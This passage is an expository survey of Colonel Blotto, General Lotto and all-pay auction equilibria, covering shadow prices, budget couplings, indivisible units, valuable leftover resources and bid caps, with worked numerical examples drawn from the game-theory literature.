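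The table shows the shadow prices and payoffs in all five equilibria. The last two columns show how much of each budget goes to A's nine favourites.

| γ | λA | λB | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's spending on A's favourites | B's spending on A's favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.289 | 0.926 | 0.538 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 0.567 | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 45% | 5% |
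| 1.764 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.762 | 0.865 | 72% | 14% |
| 6.236 | 0.289 | 0.046 | 0.538 | 0.926 | 97% | 67% |

In the last equilibrium, B spends two thirds of the budget on contests that are worth only 0.01 each to B. It does so because A bids zero in each of B's favourites 98% of the time. B wins almost all of them with low bids and has little other use for the rest of the budget, so B's shadow price is low and even A's favourites are worth bidding for. A has to defend them, which makes A's budget scarce and A's shadow price too high for A to bid much for B's favourites. B can therefore keep winning them with low bids. In the first equilibrium, the players' roles are reversed.

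The budgets can balance at several cut points because a change in γ raises spending in some contests and lowers it in others. In a single all-pay auction, both bidders spend more when their values are closer together. As γ rises, A's implicit values fall relative to B's. This brings the values closer together in contests where A is the stronger bidder, so both players spend more there, and moves them further apart in contests where B is stronger, so both spend less. At certain values of γ, the increases and decreases cancel out for both players at once. If the players agree on the values, all the contests are on the same side of the cut point, so a change in γ moves spending in the same direction in all of them.

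The players prefer different equilibria, and nothing in the game determines which one they play. If each uses the strategy from the equilibrium they like best, both concentrate on the other's favourites and neglect their own. Each then gets about 0.40, less than the lowest equilibrium payoff in the table. This can't happen when the players agree on the values, because an equilibrium strategy then guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff.

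Kovenock and Roberson show that the example still has several equilibria with different payoffs if all the budgets and values change slightly, even if the ratio aⱼ/bⱼ becomes different in every contest. They find that the same thing can happen with hard budgets.

### Contests that favour one player

The method also works if the contests are biased. In Vu and Loiseau (2021), *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, a player may have resources in place in a contest before the game starts, and one player's units may count for more than the other's. For example, an airport may need several guards to stop one attacker. If A has a head start of p in a contest and each of B's units is worth q of A's, A wins when A's bid plus p is more than q times B's bid.

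With shadow prices, each contest becomes an all-pay auction that keeps the contest's head start and difference in effectiveness. Vu and Loiseau first had to solve this auction, because earlier work covered only some cases. The shadow prices are also harder to find than before. Because a head start is a fixed amount of resources, the players' relative spending no longer depends only on the ratio of the prices, so both prices have to be found together. Vu and Loiseau use tools from topology to prove that a suitable pair always exists, and they give an algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired. In the Lotto game, the players then only need to draw their bids independently in each contest.

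## When do hard budgets break the match between two players?

A Lotto equilibrium is also a Blotto equilibrium if each player can correlate their bids across battlefields so that the total never exceeds their budget, without changing the distribution of bids on any battlefield. This holds because replacing an average budget with a hard one only removes possible deviations. The match with separate all-pay auctions therefore breaks down only when at least one player cannot correlate their bids this way.

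The total spent under such a coupling must equal the budget on every draw. Bichler and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* that average spending under the Lotto marginals already equals the budget, so a total that never exceeds the budget can never fall below it.

### When a coupling exists

Let A again be the poorer player, with budget XA, and B the richer one, with budget XB. In the Lotto equilibrium, both players' bids in contest j range up to 2vⱼXB, where vⱼ is the contest's share of the total value. With one contest and equal budgets, this is twice what either player has, so no coupling exists. In general, A must be able to afford the highest bid in every contest:

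2vⱼXB ≤ XA, or vⱼ ≤ XA/(2XB).

Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, proved that this is also enough if the players agree on the values. They used earlier work in probability theory on when random variables with given distributions can have a constant sum. If each bid is zero with some probability and otherwise uniform between zero and a highest bid, a coupling with a constant sum exists exactly when no highest bid exceeds the average total.

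For n equal contests, the condition is that XA is at least 2/n of XB. With two contests, only equal budgets meet it.

A similar test works when the players value the contests differently. The highest bid in a contest is then the lower of the two players' implicit prize values, and each player's budget must be at least that large. In the earlier example with five Lotto equilibria, both budgets are 1 and no bid exceeds 0.5, so all five are also Blotto equilibria.

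### Equal contests and a shrinking budget

Suppose B has a budget of 4 and there are four equal contests. The table shows how many contests A wins on average as A's budget shrinks.

| A's budget | Ratio XA/XB | Contests won in Lotto | Contests won in Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
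| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two games stop matching when the budget ratio XA/XB falls below 2/n, which is 0.5 here. In the Lotto game, A, the player with the smaller budget, bids in n × XA/XB contests on average, which is fewer than two below that threshold. A Blotto player who bids in only one contest has to put the whole budget there. The Lotto marginals give no single amount above zero a positive probability, so to match them in Blotto, A must bid in at least two contests on every draw. A cannot do that and also bid in fewer than two on average.

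In the Lotto game, A has an average budget of 1.5 and would bid zero in each contest five eighths of the time and up to 2 otherwise, so A would bid in 1.5 of the four contests on average. With a hard budget of 1.5, A has to bid in two. A picks the two at random and divides the budget between them at a random point. A's bid in each of the four contests is then zero half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1.5.

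B also changes strategy. In the Lotto game, B bids more than 1.5 a quarter of the time. Such bids would be wasteful in the Blotto game, where A can't bid that much. B can instead bid exactly 1.5 in each contest with probability 1/3 and otherwise bid uniformly below 1.5. This leaves B more to spend elsewhere, so A wins 0.67 contests instead of 0.75.

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the general formulas for ratios from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n:

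FA(x) = 1 − 2/n + (2/n) · x/XA for x between 0 and XA,

FB(x) = 2x(XA − XB/n)/XA² for x below XA,

and B bids exactly XA with the remaining probability. A's share of the total value is 2/n − 2XB/(n²XA), compared with XA/(2XB) in the Lotto game.

Ties now matter because if A puts all 1.5 units into one contest, A ties with B a third of the time. If they split ties equally, A wins 5/6 of a contest on average this way, more than 0.67. B would then want to bid slightly more than 1.5, but there is no smallest amount to add. Roberson and Kvasov avoid this problem in a closely related game by letting the richer player win ties at the poorer player's full budget.

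The erratum also corrects Roberson's 2006 paper, which had treated B's marginals in this range as unique. The payoffs and A's marginals are unique, but B's marginals are not. In the example, B can bid 0.5, 1 or 1.5 in every contest, each with probability 1/3. To do this, B bids 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5 two thirds of the time and 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise, in random order each time. A still can't win more than 0.67 contests on average.

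These formulas also fail when the ratio is between 1/n and 1/(n − 1). B can then match A's whole budget in all but one contest and still have something left. If B spends its whole budget without ever bidding more than XA, none of its bids can be close to zero, but the formula for FB requires some that are. Roberson's 2006 paper treats this range separately.

Part of this range has a simple solution. If A has 1.1 units, B can bid 1.1 in three contests chosen at random and 0.7 in the fourth. A can beat a bid of 0.7 in only one contest and has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right one, so A wins at most 0.25 contests on average. A can guarantee that average by bidding all 1.1 units in a contest chosen at random, because B doesn't have enough units to bid 1.1 in all four.

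When A's budget falls to 1, B can bid 1 in every contest and win them all, provided that B wins ties. A Lotto player with the same budget as A still wins half a contest on average, by occasionally bidding up to twice that budget.

### A plane and a box

With three contests, the allocations that use up A's budget form a triangle in three-dimensional space. Its corners are the allocations that put everything into one contest. The Lotto bids lie in a cube with sides of length 2XB/3. If both budgets are 1, the cube cuts off the triangle's corners and leaves the hexagon that Gross and Wagner used for one of their solutions.

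As A's budget shrinks, the triangle shrinks too, and the cube cuts off less of it. When A has two thirds of B's budget, the triangle's corners coincide with corners of the cube. If A has less than that, the triangle doesn't reach the far faces of the cube, so A can't make the highest Lotto bids.

With more contests, a higher-dimensional plane and box replace the triangle and cube. Roberson and Kvasov use the same picture to explain the change at 1/(n − 1). B now has no need to bid more than XA, so the sides of the box have length XA. Once B has more than n − 1 times A's budget, B's plane passes so close to the far corner that it misses every point in the box where a bid is zero.

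### Building a coupling

When budgets are equal, polygons can be used to construct couplings. The hemisphere over an equilateral triangle solves the game with three equal contests, and Gross and Wagner used other triangles, with sides proportional to the values, for contests of different values. Blotto picks a point under the hemisphere as before and joins it to the three corners, which divides the triangle into three smaller ones. The bids are proportional to their areas, so the bids always add up to the budget. The point's distance to each side is again uniform, so each bid is uniform between 0 and 2vⱼ times the budget, as in the Lotto equilibrium. If one contest is worth more than the other two together, no such triangle exists, and both players put their whole budget into that contest.

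For more than three equal contests, Gross and Wagner used a regular polygon with one side per contest. With four contests, the polygon is a square. The distances from any point inside the square to two opposite sides add up to its width, so the bids in those two contests always use exactly half the budget.

Gross (1950) and Jean-François Laslier (2002) extended the triangle to many contests of different values. Kovenock and Roberson describe the method as sorting the contests into three groups and using each group's total value as the length of a side. For example, contests worth 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 can form a triangle with sides 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The player then divides the bid for the 0.4 side equally between the two contests worth 0.2.

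Polygons work less well with unequal budgets, because the poorer player has to bid zero in many contests at once. A point in a polygon can lie on at most two sides, so it gives at most two zero bids. If there are ten equal contests and A has 30% of B's budget, A has to bid zero in seven of them on average. Roberson's method uses the plane of all allocations that use up the budget, which includes allocations with up to n − 1 zeros.

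Bichler and Ghosh give an explicit recipe that also works for unequal budgets. Suppose there are three equal contests, and A has a budget of 5 and B has 6. To match the Lotto marginals, A must bid zero in each contest with probability 1/6 and otherwise bid uniformly between 0 and 4. A can do this by picking one row of the table below with the stated probability, then picking a random point on the line between that row's two allocations.

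| Probability | One end of the line | Other end of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 0 |
| 5/24 | 0, 1, 4 | 4, 0, 1 |
| 1/6 | 1, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 1 |
| 1/8 | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 1 |

At every point on these lines, the three bids add up to 5. The first two bids are uniform between 0 and 4, and the third is zero half the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 4. A then assigns the three bids to the contests in random order, which gives each contest the right marginal distribution.

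For more contests, Bichler and Ghosh first decide at random which contests get nothing, until at most one is undecided. They then merge the other contests into at most three groups and divide each group's bid in fixed proportions, much as Laslier did. This leaves at most four bids to couple.

### Contests of different values

Roberson's 2006 solution covered only contests of equal value. In *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry extended it to contests that form groups of equal value. Each player gives every group a fixed share of the budget, proportional to the group's total value, and uses Roberson's method within the group. This requires XA/XB to be more than 2 divided by the number of contests in the smallest group, so every group needs at least three contests.

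Perchet and colleagues found a much weaker condition by letting a player move resources between groups from one draw to the next. Suppose three contests are worth 0.2 each and four are worth 0.1 each. The method with fixed group budgets works only if A has more than two thirds of B's budget, but 40% is enough under the weaker condition.

If A has even less, any equilibrium must have different marginals, and no general formula for them is known when the contests differ in value. Bichler and Ghosh give an algorithm that comes as close to an equilibrium as desired, for any budgets and any contest values that the players agree on. It builds up a mixture of affordable allocations, rather than starting from the Lotto marginals, and adjusts the mixture until the opponent can gain almost nothing by changing strategy.

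### Two contests

With two contests, a player who spends the whole budget chooses only how much to bid in the first, and the rest goes to the second. Gross and Wagner solved this case with strategies that use only a few different bids.

Suppose two contests are worth the same, and B has a budget of 4 while A has 3. B bids 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 in the first contest, with equal probability, and the rest in the second. A bids 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the first contest, also with equal probability, and the rest in the second. B always wins at least one contest and wins both a quarter of the time, so on average B wins 1.25 contests and A wins 0.75. If one contest is worth c times as much as the other, each bid's probability is instead c times that of the next.

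A wins 0.75 contests on average, which happens to equal the Lotto payoff, even though A could not make the highest Lotto bids, which are 4. At most other budget ratios, the payoffs differ as well as the bids. With a budget of 2.5, A wins 0.5 contests instead of the Lotto payoff of 0.625. A larger budget doesn't help A until it reaches 2⅔, when A's winnings jump to 0.67.

### Indivisible units

Soldiers come in whole numbers, and Borel's 1921 note considered both divisible and indivisible resources, according to *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024). The game with indivisible units does not always approach the divisible game as the units shrink. Ties are common with indivisible units, and a player who could bid slightly more would win them. Bichler and Ghosh describe a game with two contests in which one player could gain 1/12 of the total value by bidding a fractional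 number of units, however small the units are.

Sergiu Hart made the main advance on indivisible units in 2008, again by way of a Lotto game. Dziubiński retraces the argument in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025). Suppose each player divides their units into n piles and assigns the piles to contests at random. The pile sizes define a probability distribution over whole numbers whose average is the budget divided by n. In Hart's Lotto game, players can choose any distribution over whole numbers with that average. If both players can produce their equilibrium distributions with actual piles, then assigning those piles at random is an equilibrium of the Blotto game.

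For example, suppose the players have budgets of 11 and 6 units for four equal contests. The poorer player makes piles of 4, 2, 0 and 0. The richer player tosses a coin to choose between piles of 5, 3, 2 and 1 and piles of 4, 4, 2 and 1. If a tie counts as half a win, a bid of y by the poorer player wins at most 3y/16 of a contest on average, so six units win at most 1.125 contests. A bid of x by the richer player wins at most 3/8 + x/8 of a contest, so 11 units in four contests win at most 2.875. These limits add up to 4, so neither player can do better. The poorer player wins slightly more than the 1.09 contests they would win if units could be divided.

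If the poorer player has five units instead of six, this method fails. The Lotto equilibrium requires them to bid only 0, 2 or 4, and four even numbers can't add up to 5.

Hart solved the game for equal budgets and for some budgets that are nearly equal. Dziubiński solved most of the other cases with three or more contests, including many with odd budgets, for which he restricted the distributions that players can choose in the Lotto game. If the richer player has 11 units and there are four contests, the results are as follows:

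| Poorer player's units | Solution |
|---|---|
| 9 to 11 | Hart |
| 4 to 8 | Dziubiński |
| 3 | Open |
| 2 | Dziubiński |
| 1 | Trivial, since the richer player can put at least two units everywhere |

If the richer player has s units to divide among n contests, the game is open when the poorer player has more than s/n units but fewer than 2(⌈s/n⌉ − 1), where ⌈s/n⌉ is s/n rounded up. For large budgets, this means the poorer player has roughly between 1/n and 2/n of the richer player's budget, the same range where the Lotto solution fails for divisible units. Six cases with three contests are also open, the smallest with budgets of 7 and 5. These cases have no general formula, but a computer can solve any one game if the budgets are reasonably small.

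## What happens when unspent resources keep their value?

In the standard Blotto game, leftover budget is worthless, so nobody saves any. But lobbyists, parties to a lawsuit and firms in a research race can keep the money they don't spend. In Dmitriy Kvasov's version of the game, from *Contests with limited resources* (2007), each contest is worth v and each unit a player keeps is worth 1. The game is therefore n simultaneous all-pay auctions with a limit on each player's total bids.

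Kvasov solved the game for equal budgets, and Roberson and Kvasov published a solution for unequal budgets in 2012. They assume all contests are worth the same to both players. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) describes their model as a Blotto game with linear costs.

### The full cost of a bid

Let A again be the poorer player, with budget XA, and B the richer one, with budget XB. Each unit that A bids now costs A the unit itself, worth 1, as well as its shadow price λA. So 1 + λA takes the place of λA in the condition for A's bids:

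d/dx [v · FB(x) − (1 + λA)x] = 0.

A's implicit prize value is therefore v/(1 + λA), instead of v/λA as in the standard game.

This change limits the implicit value to at most v, because using a unit always gives up at least 1 in value. In the standard game, a player with budget to spare has a very low shadow price, and so a very high implicit value. Here, a player who already has as much budget as they want to spend has a shadow price of zero and bids as if they had no budget limit.

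In the simplest case, both players have the same budget, X. If 2X/n is at most v, they spend all of it, and each bids uniformly between 0 and 2X/n in each contest, as in the standard game. If 2X/n is more than v, they bid uniformly between 0 and v and save the rest. Roberson and Kvasov report that Kvasov found this equilibrium by rescaling the one from the standard game, and showed that the unique equilibrium marginals of the two games correspond one to one.

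Suppose Alice and Bob, who each have a budget of 1 for three contests, can now keep what they don't spend. If each contest is worth 1, they still bid uniformly between 0 and 2/3 and spend everything. Each wins contests worth 1.5 on average and spends 1, for an average gain of 0.5. If each contest is worth only 1/2, they bid uniformly between 0 and 1/2. Each then wins contests worth 0.75 on average and spends 0.75 on average, so the average gain is zero. Their budgets still matter a little, because three independent bids of up to 1/2 could add up to 1.5, which is more than either has. So they have to correlate their bids, for example by using the hemisphere method to spend exactly 0.75 every time.

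### Modified budgets

With unequal budgets, we first have to work out how much each player wants to spend. Roberson and Kvasov call a player's average total spending in equilibrium their "modified budget". Write MA and MB for the two players' modified budgets. If A is not too poor, the equilibrium marginals are the standard ones with modified budgets in place of the real ones:

FA(x) = 1 − MA/MB + (MA/MB) · nx/(2MB),

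FB(x) = nx/(2MB),

for bids between 0 and 2MB/n. The payoffs are what each player wins minus what they spend:

A: nvMA/(2MB) − MA,

B: nv(1 − MA/(2MB)) − MB.

Roberson and Kvasov's first theorem distinguishes three cases:

- **Neither player spends everything.** This happens when A has more than nv/2. Both shadow prices are zero, both players bid uniformly between 0 and v, and both spend nv/2 on average. Neither makes a profit.
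- **Only A spends everything.** A has less than nv/2, but B has more than √(nvXA/2). B spends exactly that amount on average and keeps the rest.
- **Both spend everything.** B has less than √(nvXA/2), and the bids are exactly the same as in the standard game.

The square root comes from the two-bidder auction. When B has budget to spare, B's implicit value is v, and A's implicit value, w, is lower. A then bids w²/(2v) on average in each contest. Over n contests these bids must add up to A's budget, XA, so w = √(2vXA/n). B bids w/2 on average in each contest, for a total of √(nvXA/2).

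In the standard game, the players bid the same way whether each contest is worth 1 or 100. Here the value of a contest matters, because the players compare it with the value of the units they could keep. The table shows the results for the earlier example with four contests and budgets of 3 and 4.

| Value of each contest | A spends | B spends | Highest bid | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
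| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.46 | 1.73 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A starts to spend its whole budget when v, the value of each contest, reaches 1.5, and B when v reaches 8/3. Above 8/3, the players' bids stop changing. Their implicit values stay at 2 for A and 8/3 for B, as in the standard game, because each player's 1 + λ rises in proportion to v.

### Budgets of 1 and 3

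Suppose four contests are worth 1 each, and A has a budget of 1 and B a budget of 3. A's budget is less than nv/2 = 2, so A spends all of it. B's budget is more than √2, or about 1.41, so B spends only that amount and keeps about 1.59.

A's implicit value is about 0.71 and B's is 1. In each contest, B bids uniformly between 0 and 0.71. A bids zero 29% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly over the same range. A wins 1.41 contests on average and spends 1, for a payoff of 0.41. B wins 2.59 and spends 1.41, for a payoff of 1.17. A would win 1.41 more contests per extra unit spent, so A would like to spend more than they have. B would win exactly 1 more per extra unit, which is no better than keeping the unit.

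The standard Blotto game with the same budgets has no exact match with separate auctions, because A would need to bid up to 1.5 in a contest but has only 1. Instead, A bids zero half the time in each contest and otherwise bids up to 1, winning only half a contest on average. Each extra unit that B spends wins another half a contest, so B spends all 3 when leftovers are worthless. If a spare unit were worth as much as a whole contest, B would stop at 1.41. The highest bid that A has to match would then be only 0.71, which is within A's budget.

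The match is exact in the standard game when A has more than 2/n of B's budget. When leftovers keep their value, it is exact when

XA > (2/n) · min(v, XB).

Once B has more than v, increasing B's budget further doesn't affect this test. In the example, A needs more than 0.5 whether B has 3 units or 3 million. Raising the value of the contests can end the match, however. If they were worth more than 2 each, B would again want to spend all 3 units, and A would again win only half a contest.

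Roberson and Kvasov also prove that the marginals, spending and payoffs are unique whenever this condition holds. Roberson's argument for the standard game relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, but here both players gain if they both bid less. Roberson and Kvasov therefore first show that spending is unique. They start from any equilibrium with average spending of MA and MB. A could switch to the marginals given above without changing how much they spend, and would then win at least MA/(2MB) of the total value. B could hold A to that share in the same way, so the amounts the players spend determine how they divide the prizes. If those amounts differed from the ones in the theorem, at least one player could gain by changing how much they spend. Once spending is fixed, each player can gain prizes only at the other's expense, so the argument for the standard game applies.

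### When a smaller budget helps

When unspent resources keep their value, a player can gain by having a smaller budget, which never happens in the standard game. In the table, B's budget is always 3 and each of the four contests is worth 1.

| A's budget | A spends | B spends | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.17 |
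| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0 | 3.20 |

If both players have at least 2 units, they bid so much that neither makes a profit. If player A has less than 2, player B can win most of the contests with lower bids, so B spends less and each unit A bids wins more. A player with 2 units would therefore raise their payoff from 0 to 0.41 if they could publicly lock 1 unit away until the bidding ended.

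This no longer holds when A's budget falls to 0.5. The highest bid in the matching auction is then also 0.5, so A can only just afford it. Up to a point, each extra unit B bids wins back exactly 1, so B is willing to spend any amount between 1 and 1.5 on average. Each of these amounts gives a different equilibrium. B's payoff is 2 in all of them, but A's falls from 0.5 to 0 as B spends more.

If A's budget is any smaller and A still spends all of it, each extra unit B bids wins B more than it costs. B therefore bids more, until A's bids only break even and A starts to save too.

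### Very unequal budgets

Suppose A has 0.4 and B has 3, and B again wins ties at A's full budget. In the standard game, B would bid 0.4 in all four contests and win them all. Here, those bids would use 1.6 units that B could otherwise keep. If B always bid this way, A would bid nothing, and B could then win just as often with tiny bids. But if B made only tiny bids, A would start bidding, so both players have to randomise, even though B has enough to win every contest.

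Roberson and Kvasov's third theorem gives a new equilibrium for this case:

FA(x) = 1 − XA/v + x/v for x between 0 and XA,

FB(x) = x/v for x below XA,

and B bids exactly XA with the remaining probability. In the example, A bids zero in each contest 60% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly up to 0.4. B bids exactly 0.4 in each contest 60% of the time and otherwise bids uniformly below that. A bid of x wins A the contest with probability x, so A breaks even on every bid. A positive bid of x wins B the contest with probability 0.6 + x, so B gains 0.6 whatever the bid. Over the four contests, B gains 2.4, the same as by bidding 0.4 in all of them.

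Each player can correlate their own bids across contests to stay within budget. A picks two contests at random and bids zero in the others. With probability 0.6, A divides 0.3 between the two at a random point, and otherwise A bids between 0.3 and 0.4 in only one of them. B bids 0.4 in two contests chosen at random and at most 0.5 in total in the other two. B's total is therefore at most 1.3, and this equilibrium also works for any larger budget.

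If B has less than 1.3, the relationship to the standard game returns in stages. The table shows these stages for four contests worth 1 each, when A has 0.4.

| B's budget | A's payoff | Comparison with the standard game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.6 to 0.6 | Same bids, and no other equilibrium marginals |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 0.1 | The same bids are an equilibrium, but B has others |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0 | Related bids, but not one to one |
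| 1.3 or more | 0 | No relationship |

In the second row, both players spend everything, so being allowed to keep leftovers makes no difference. As in the standard game, A's marginals are unique but B's are not.

In the third row, both players have to bid certain fixed amounts with positive probability, and the results depend on the tie-breaking rule. To see the method with larger numbers, suppose A has 1.1, B has 4 and each of the four contests is worth 4. In each contest, B bids exactly 1.1 with probability 70% and exactly 0.55 with probability 2.5%, and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 1.1. A would only break even against the uniform bids. But by bidding more than 0.55 in one contest, A also beats B's bids of exactly 0.55, for an expected profit of 4 × 0.025 = 0.1. A can't do this in two contests, because that would take more than 1.1 units.

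The fourth row includes budgets for which A still has a chance in the standard game. For example, if B has 1.5, B can't match A's full budget in all four contests, so A wins some of the time and makes a positive payoff. When leftovers keep their value, B chooses to spend at most 1.3, and A's payoff is zero. The two games differ here because B saves only when leftovers keep their value.

In their 2008 working paper, Roberson and Kvasov stated that the equilibrium marginals in the fourth row were unique. They dropped this claim in the 2010 version and said that other equilibria exist with different payoffs. With only two contests, the marginals are not unique for any budgets, although the payoffs often are.

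### One auction with a limit on bids

Economists had already studied how a spending limit affects a single all-pay auction. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Che and Gale modelled a law that caps what each lobbyist can give a politician at a fixed amount m. In their model, two lobbyists value a political favour at v₁ and v₂, with v₁ higher, and they split ties equally.

If the cap m is below v₂/2, both lobbyists bid the cap, so neither can outbid the other and each wins half the time. If the cap is between v₂/2 and v₂, both randomise over low bids up to 2m − v₂ and also bid exactly m with positive probability. Neither bids anything in between, because a small increase to m would turn many losses into ties.

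In the auction with values of 8/3 and 2, the bidders spend 1.75 in total on average. With a cap of 1.5, the stronger bidder bids 1.5 half the time and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 1. The weaker bidder bids zero a quarter of the time, bids 1.5 with probability 3/8 and otherwise bids between 0 and 1. Each bidder spends the same on average as without a cap and wins just as often. With a cap of 0.95, both bid 0.95, so total spending rises to 1.9. This lower cap stops the stronger bidder from scaring off the weaker one with high bids, but the favour then goes less often to the lobbyist who values it most.

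A cap can also bring in bidders who would otherwise stay out. Without a cap, a third bidder with a value of 1.9 who joins the auction with values 8/3 and 2 always bids zero. With a cap of 0.6, all three can bid 0.6 in equilibrium, for a total of 1.8, since a one-in-three chance of winning is worth more than 0.6 to each of them.

The results for a capped auction depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule. In *Tie-breaks and bid-caps in all-pay auctions*, Szech (2015) finds that every tie-breaking rule leads to a different set of equilibria. An organiser who can choose the rule and wants to maximise total bids prefers a looser cap than the best one in Che and Gale's model.

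Roberson and Kvasov present their game as an extension of this kind of auction, but a budget that covers several auctions usually works differently from a cap on each one. *Simultaneous All-Pay Auctions with Budget Constraints* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2025) gives an example. Suppose two players each have a budget of 1, and each prize is worth 3. With one prize, both players bid 1 and tie. With two prizes, each player can split their budget at a random point, so that each bid is uniform between 0 and 1.

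With one prize, a player has nothing else to bid for, and a slightly larger budget would turn a tie into a certain win. Because the budget's value jumps, no fixed price per unit can describe it. With two prizes, a fixed price works because each extra unit bid in one auction must be taken from the other. Each player's full cost per unit is 3, so their implicit prize value is 3/3 = 1. In an auction with that prize value and no budget limit, the equilibrium is for both players to bid uniformly between 0 and 1.

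When budgets are very unequal, however, each contest matches a single auction with budget limits. Liu and colleagues also solve the one-prize auction for bidders with different budgets. If both value the prize at 1 and their budgets are 0.4 and 3, their bids have the same distributions as in each of the four contests in Roberson and Kvasov's new equilibrium. A's shadow price is zero in that equilibrium because A is willing to leave some units unspent. The other three contests therefore don't add to the cost of a bid. A's budget matters only because it limits A's bid in each contest to 0.4.

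## Can an all-pay auction be solved as a Lotto game?

*Allocation Games with Caps* (Hart, 2016) uses the Lotto game to solve the all-pay auction, whereas the earlier sections used the auction to solve Lotto and Blotto games. A bidder in an all-pay auction cares about how often they win and how much they pay on average, and Hart separates the bidder's problem into two decisions. Each bidder first chooses an average bid, then the distribution of bids with that average that wins most often. Hart calls the first decision an "expenditure game", and the second is a General Lotto game with one contest.

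### The expenditure game

The weaker bidder, A, values the prize at vA, and the stronger bidder, B, values it at vB. Suppose A spends a on average and B spends b. With these averages fixed, each bidder only wants to win as often as possible, and one wins whenever the other loses. If a is at most b and both play their best Lotto strategies, A wins with probability a/(2b).

Dulleck, Frijters and Podczeck (2006) give a simple reason for this formula in *All-pay Auctions with Budget Constraints and Fair Insurance*. A can take a fair gamble that turns a into b with probability a/b and into nothing otherwise. When the gamble succeeds, A has as much as B and wins half the time.

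The payoffs in the expenditure game, when a is at most b, are therefore

A: vA · a/(2b) − a,

B: vB · (1 − a/(2b)) − b.

If A spends more than B, the two winning chances are swapped. A strategy is now a single number instead of a probability distribution, and *Game Theoretical Snapshots* (Hart, 2015) calls the remaining game a "simple game on a rectangle".

While A spends less than B, each extra unit changes A's payoff by vA/(2b) − 1, however much A already spends. If this were positive, A would spend more. If it were negative, A would spend nothing, and B could then win with almost no spending. So it must be zero, which gives b = vA/2. B spends up to the point where one more unit wins back exactly what it costs:

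vB · a/(2b²) = 1, so a = vA²/(2vB).

A's payoff is 0 and B's is vB − vA. A cannot spend more than B in equilibrium, because the same steps would then give a = vB/2 and b = vB²/(2vA), making b at least as large as a.

If the values are 2 and 8/3, A spends 3/4 and B spends 1. The table shows what B would get by spending other amounts.

| B's average spending | B's chance of winning | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
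| 0.5 | 33% | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.17 |

A breaks even at any average up to 1 and loses money above that. The best Lotto strategies for averages of 3/4 and 1 give the same bids as the direct solution of this auction, so the spending and payoffs also match.

### Why the two decisions can be separated

In the expenditure game, when one bidder changes their spending, both bidders switch to the best Lotto strategies for the new amounts. In the actual auction, the other bidder can't respond to the change because they don't see how much their rival plans to spend. The reduction works only if this difference doesn't matter.

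In an equilibrium of the auction, neither bidder can win more often without spending more on average. Their bids are therefore also an equilibrium of the Lotto game with the same average bids. With two players, every equilibrium of a Lotto game with one contest gives the same chances of winning, so the formula above applies.

A cannot gain in the expenditure game by switching from a to another amount. If A could, A's best Lotto strategy for the new amount would guarantee the corresponding chance of winning against any bids by B that average b, including the bids B makes in the auction. A could then gain in the auction too, which contradicts the assumption that it is in equilibrium. The same argument works for B, so every equilibrium of the auction must have the spending found above.

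We still have to check that the Lotto strategies are an equilibrium of the auction. In an equilibrium, neither bidder can gain by changing how much they spend, or win more often with the same spending. The Lotto strategies meet both conditions in the standard auction, but some do not if bids have to be whole numbers.

Suppose two bidders value the prize at 3 and both always bid 1. This is an equilibrium of the Lotto game in which each player's bids must average 1, since no other whole-number bids with that average win more than half the time. In the auction, each bidder gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but could get 3 − 2 = 1 by bidding 2. In the auction's equilibrium, both bid 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. These bids also average 1, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

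Dziubiński and Jahn (2023), in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, prove that every equilibrium of the whole-number auction is also a Lotto equilibrium. They use the known solutions of whole-number Lotto games to find all the equilibria of the auction. Some results differ from the standard auction. If both bidders value the prize at 4, each can, in equilibrium, choose between bids of 0 and 2 with equal probability, or between bids of 1 and 3 with equal probability. A bidder's payoff is 1 if the rival uses the first pair and 0 if the rival uses the second, whichever pair the bidder uses. Mixtures of the two pairs give every payoff in between.

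### Promises to voters

Before Hart, economists had used the all-pay auction to solve the Lotto game. In *Campaign spending regulation in a model of redistributive politics*, Sahuguet and Persico (2006) study two parties that compete by promising voters money or local projects. Apart from these promises, voters consider one party better. Dziubiński and Jahn explain that Sahuguet and Persico relate this kind of game to the all-pay auction and use the auction's equilibrium to find the game's.

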